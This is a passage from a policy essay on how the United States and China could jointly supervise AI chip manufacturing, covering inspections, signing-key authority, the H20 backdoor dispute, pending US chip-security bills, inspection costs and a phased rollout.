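The counter is attractive because it would record violations between visits, but it has to be long enough not to return to zero too soon. At two gigahertz, a 32-bit counter returns to zero after about two seconds, while a 64-bit one takes 292 years. The counter also has to keep its value when the power is off. Random challenges don't require new hardware, but they need a live connection, which some secure data centres won't allow.

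Chips can also check their neighbours. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which compliant chips exchange data with non-compliant chips that don't log their activity. To prevent this, each compliant chip could require a certificate from any chip that tries to connect to it. A chip whose certificate the registry had revoked would then lose access to the rest of the cluster, provided its neighbours had an up-to-date revocation list. An owner could still avoid the check by building a cluster entirely from unbound chips.

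## Securing a rival state's consent and keeping access

These checks require the host to let inspectors into its plants and keep letting them in. The host could accept supervision, learn how the inspectors work, and expel them once it had enough chips. The rival could use its inspectors to slow or study the host's production.

### What the host fears

The host's most obvious fear is that a foreign power could switch off its chips by refusing to renew their licences. With Petrie's example licence, a data centre would stop within about six days. A one-time unlocking key is much less threatening, because a chip that has received one works until it wears out, whatever happens to the agreement. The inspectorate would give up the power to stop a hidden chip later, but a first agreement probably has to accept that limit.

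The die balance would also give inspectors the host's exact yields. Foreign analysts now have to estimate how many good dies SMIC gets from each wafer. The United States is trying to restrict SMIC's equipment, and the proposed MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). American officials who saw SMIC's yield every month could work out which restrictions hurt most and tighten those. To limit this, the parties could use inspectors from third countries, keep the wafer maps in a sealed room at the plant, and let only the result of each comparison leave the site.

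Shipping lists are also sensitive because they could show which chips go to the armed forces. Inspectors at the plant need to know which chips left, but not the customers' names. A separate team could hold the delivery addresses for later checks at data centres.

The third fear concerns the root key, which gives every device certificate its authority. If a foreign government held the root key for Chinese chips, it could refuse to certify new ones, or certify chips that didn't exist and then accuse China of hiding them.

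### The H20 dispute

A dispute over NVIDIA's H20, a reduced-performance chip for the Chinese market, shows that a company's assurances can achieve little. In July 2025 the US government said it would let NVIDIA resume H20 sales to China. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the chip and supply documents. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

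NVIDIA denied the allegation. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (August 2025) that the company's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that hackers would eventually find any such control, and compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. He considered features for finding or wiping a lost phone different because they are optional and the user controls them.

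Bloomberg reported in August 2025, after NVIDIA's denial, that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so the security complaint may partly have been industrial policy. But even a regulator concerned only with security would have had trouble checking whether the denial was true.

Events since then have weakened Reber's distinction between optional features and outside control. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. It monitors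 chips and is not a kill switch, but those customers can no longer decline it. Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, which is much closer to what the Chinese regulator alleged.

Beijing has also objected to the American bills. In July 2026 it denounced the chip measures heading for the US defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Pressure for more tracking is likely to continue, because NVIDIA's Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he believes people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

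Supervised provisioning should be easier for China to accept than buying the H20, because China could check the chip itself instead of relying on an American company's promise. Huawei designs the Ascend, so Chinese engineers would know the whole circuit, and the foreign elements would be the inspectorate's public key and the equipment on the test floor. The engineers could confirm that the chip accepts an unlocking message and has no circuit for an "off" message. Chinese regulators would probably still treat any new bill in Congress as evidence about the inspectors' equipment, which is a good reason to let them choose sample HSMs and take them apart.

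### What the inspector fears

The inspector's main fear is that the host will leave the agreement once it has what it wants, but access can also end gradually. The United States and Russia paused inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, so the inspectors never went back. A chip plant could likewise close to visitors for a health alert, a renovation or a secret military order.

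Hidden lines are a bigger problem once inspectors occupy the declared ones, because they become the only place to make unregistered chips. Even a small line could make many. Assuming wafer test takes five minutes per die, one tester running all year could handle about 105,000 dies, enough for 52,000 two-die packages. The host would also need wafers and packaging, which inspectors have a better chance of noticing. An agreement that covers test floors but not foundries would therefore leave its largest gap where the host could exploit it most easily.

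Delay matters because people can move chips quickly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them inside the site's perimeter. That would be far too long for inspecting something as easy to move as a tray of dies. Uranium enrichment plants offer a better model. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge plants agreed with international inspectors on short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls. The operator has two hours to let the inspectors in and can use that time to cover sensitive equipment. Two hours might be acceptable at a test floor if resident inspectors were already watching the exits.

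Co-signing gives the host a reason not to delay inspectors. If the inspectorate's HSM signs only while inspectors have full access, keeping them out stops the plant's output. Huawei's 1.5 million chips a year come to about 4,100 a day. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, a day without signatures would hold up about $82 million worth of chips. But the same arrangement would let inspectors stop production by inventing a dispute, so the agreement has to specify who can sign when one side refuses.

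### Dividing authority over the root key

Governments could divide this authority in four main ways:

- **National roots with cross-inspection.** Each state certifies and unlocks its own chips, and the other's inspectors watch but sign nothing.
- **A joint root.** The two states hold shares of one key, and every new chip in either country needs both shares.
- **An international body.** The body holds the root key and signs for every plant.
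- **Reciprocal supervision.** Each state's inspectors work in the other's plants and co-sign its chips. A neutral state can replace a signer that has left, but cannot sign for the state that left.

The table tests these arrangements against a walkout. It assumes that a chip won't compute until it has a valid unlocking key.

| Arrangement | Who can release new host chips if the host leaves | Who can release them if the rival leaves | Whose existing chips stop if the host leaves and licences need renewal |
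|---|---|---|---|
| National roots | The host | The host | Nobody's |
| Joint root | Nobody | Nobody | Both sides' |
| International body | The body, which would presumably refuse | The body | The host's |
| Reciprocal supervision | Nobody, unless the neutral state breaks the rules | The host and the neutral state | The host's |

If the parties use one-time unlocking keys instead of renewable licences, every chip they have already released keeps working in all four cases.

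National roots would be the easiest arrangement for a host to accept, but also the weakest. If the host walked out, the rival would have an accurate record of the chips certified up to that day, and its verifiers could reject any later certificate. But that rejection wouldn't matter to the host if it was using the new chips at home.

With a joint root, either the United States or China could stop AI chip production in both countries by leaving the agreement. It is hard to imagine either government accepting that.

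An international body would avoid this problem, but it would have a great deal of power, and some country would have to host its HSM. If the HSM were in Geneva, Switzerland could seize it. The body could divide its key among offices in several countries so that no single government could take it. It would also need a budget that neither rival could cut off.

Reciprocal supervision looks like the best of the four because the state that leaves suffers most of the losses. Choosing a neutral state would be difficult, since a small country might give in to pressure from a large trading partner. Requiring signatures from two neutral states would make this less likely.

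Geography also complicates reciprocity, because most of the plants known to package or test NVIDIA's and AMD's chips are in Taiwan. Taipei is unlikely to admit Chinese officials to TSMC's plants, and Beijing may refuse to sign anything that treats Taiwan as a separate party. Inspectors from third countries could work there on China's behalf, but China would have to trust them as much as its own staff. American plants would be simpler politically, but US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. The rules also restrict Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, which might include helping to certify Huawei's chips as an inspector. Both governments would need to write exemptions into their laws.

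None of these arrangements could permanently hold back a government with its own foundry. After leaving, China could make new masks with a different public key or no lock. Assuming that took five months, Huawei would lose about 625,000 chips of output at its 2026 rate, and the other side would have that time to respond. China could shorten the delay by preparing the new masks in secret, so inspectors should look for unexplained mask orders and partly finished wafers.

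The agreement should also set out how a party can leave. Huawei could make another 375,000 chips during a three-month notice period, so inspectors should stay and keep certifying chips until the period ends. The two sides would then erase the plant's signing key together and keep their copies of the log. If the host expelled the inspectors early, its chips from that period would remain locked.

### What American law already covers

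The nearest legal precedent for relying on a packaging plant is an American export rule from January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI dies through intermediaries, as Huawei had apparently done at TSMC. The rule presumes that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or smaller process is a restricted AI chip. An exporter can overcome the presumption if an approved packager attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This limit rises later for packages without high-bandwidth memory. Trusted chip designers, and foundries that package the chips themselves outside China, have other ways to overcome the presumption.

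The packager calculates the transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the total area of the dies. A 300-square-millimetre die with 90 million transistors per square millimetre has 27 billion, which is below the limit, but a package with two of them has 54 billion, which is above it. The rule relies on packagers because a foundry that ships single dies may not know how many will go into each package.

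This rule is useful evidence that a government will give a test and packaging firm a formal role in controlling AI chips. But the packager vouches for the chip's size, not its identity, and has a commercial reason to be honest because it wants to stay on the approved list. The rule sends no inspectors to the plant. It also has little effect on a die that SMIC makes for Huawei and a Chinese firm packages, because nobody in that supply chain seeks American approval.

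The Chip Security Act is closer to becoming law than when its House committee approved it. In July 2026 the Senate's leading amendment to the defence bill was set to include it along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Faisal reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, and that he gave it on 3 December. As of 4 December, negotiators were expected to release the full defence bill within days.

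Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a detailed text for the House defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on data-centre AI chips that go to or move within a foreign country. The mechanism could be site audits, location pings, a reliable company's statement that it still has all its chips, or another method Commerce considers good enough. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The final wording may differ from earlier versions.

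Several limits in Huizenga's text are important for provisioning:

- It doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware.
- It doesn't direct Commerce to apply the requirements to foundries, unless they also design the chip.
- It doesn't direct Commerce to apply them to chips inside the United States.
- Commerce could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American companies and there were enough foreign chips without such mechanisms.

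The provision on kill switches would give China only limited reassurance, because the bill does not order Commerce to require one but does not forbid it either. The bill is also far from supervising Huawei, since under its waiver a large supply of untracked Ascend chips could become a reason to relax the rules for NVIDIA. The audits take place where customers use the chips, so neither the bill nor the packager rule would get an inspector onto a Chinese test floor.

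Rehman criticises the committee's version of the bill for making the record of chips optional and for describing audits only as "periodic", which would let an owner prepare for them. Both criticisms also apply to Huizenga's text. Under a later agreement, a complete record of exported chips would give inspectors a starting list of NVIDIA chips outside the United States.

Huizenga's text would require Commerce to consider more flexible export rules for countries buying chips that have security mechanisms, an idea that could help with consent. An agreement with China could apply the same idea to chip making, giving China better access to chips or equipment in return for inspections. The other two bills would make such an offer harder. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.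 A president who wanted to trade chips for inspections might then have to persuade both Congress and China.

### Cost and delay

Inspectors would be cheap compared with the chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that administering the act would take ten full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. Those employees would write regulations and process licences rather than visit plants, but $240,000 is a reasonable starting point for an inspector's pay. The table applies it to the 70 to 170 inspectors needed for seven to 17 Chinese sites.

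| Yearly cost | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Congressional Budget Office figure for each inspector | $17–41 million |
| Housing, travel and interpreters | Assumed equal to pay | $17–41 million |
| Sockets, HSMs, cameras and seals | Assumed $2 million per site every four years | $4–9 million |
| Laboratory for examining chips | Assumed | $30 million |
| Total | | About $67–120 million |

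The total comes to $45 to $80 per chip across 1.5 million chips, less than 0.5% of the assumed $20,000 price. Covering the 18 known sites that handle NVIDIA's and AMD's chips, plus the three planned in the United States, would take another 210 inspectors and $50 million in pay.

Tavenner reports a less favourable result for inspections at customers' sites. Researchers at CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than location pings. Inspectors are better used on test floors because so many chips pass through each floor. In the Chinese case, each inspector would cover roughly 9,000 to 21,000 chips a year. The pings also depend on properly provisioned keys, so spending at the plant makes them more reliable.

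Delay could cost more than the inspectors. The tests take about ten seconds per package in the inspector's socket, but finished chips would also wait for both sides to close each batch. If a $20,000 chip loses 30% of its value each year as better ones appear, each day of waiting costs about $16 per chip, or $25 million a year for Huawei's output. Five days would cost as much as the larger inspectorate, and two weeks would cost about $345 million. The agreement should set a deadline for closing a batch, such as 24 hours, and require both sides to release the chips that nobody disputes. Hiring more inspectors to meet the deadline would probably save money.

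### Phasing in supervision and registering older chips

Waiting for perfect hardware would let the unsupervised stock grow. Chips with stronger security are probably years away, but inspectors could start counting dies much earlier. A gradual start might look like this:

1. In the first six months, both governments exchange lists of sites and stocks, and each lets inspectors practise at one plant. Production continues even if the trial goes badly.
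2. By the end of the first year, inspectors count dies and seal scrap at every declared plant.
3. In the second year, both sides co-sign certificates for chips that already have their own keys.
4. When new designs are ready, the plants make only chips that need an unlocking key.

Each step should begin in both countries on the same day, so that neither side exposes its plants and then waits for the other. The trial visits would let the host see what inspectors record before its production depends on them.

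Supervision should cover every die tested after the start date, including dies the foundry made earlier, so that a new die bank isn't exempt.

Chips finished before supervision begins are harder to supervise. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will have made 2.3 million Ascend chips in 2025 and 2026. If supervision began in January 2027 and output stayed at 1.5 million a year, those older chips would be 61% of the total after one year and 34% after three. These percentages exclude chips made before 2025 and do not account for chips that wear out. They also overstate the older chips' share of computing power if newer ones are faster. If supervision began in January 2029, with output at the same rate, there would be 5.3 million unsupervised chips.

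The parties would need a registration campaign for these chips. The host would declare where they are, and inspectors would count them, record their serial numbers and collect signatures from any that have device identity keys. Older chips without such keys would need tamper-evident tags or physical fingerprints, and inspectors would have to check them more often because a tag is easier to move than a key.

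A smuggled H100 in China already has a unique key that NVIDIA certified, so it would be among the easiest old chips to register. But its owner would have to admit to having a smuggled chip, and the declaration could help American prosecutors trace the sellers. Without an amnesty, few owners would come forward, and more than 450,000 smuggled NVIDIA chips might stay off the registry. An amnesty would reward the buyers, which would be unpopular in a Congress that is trying to stop the smuggling. The amnesty could cover only chips that arrived before the agreement was announced and that owners declare within, say, six months. After that, inspectors could treat any undeclared chip they found as a violation.
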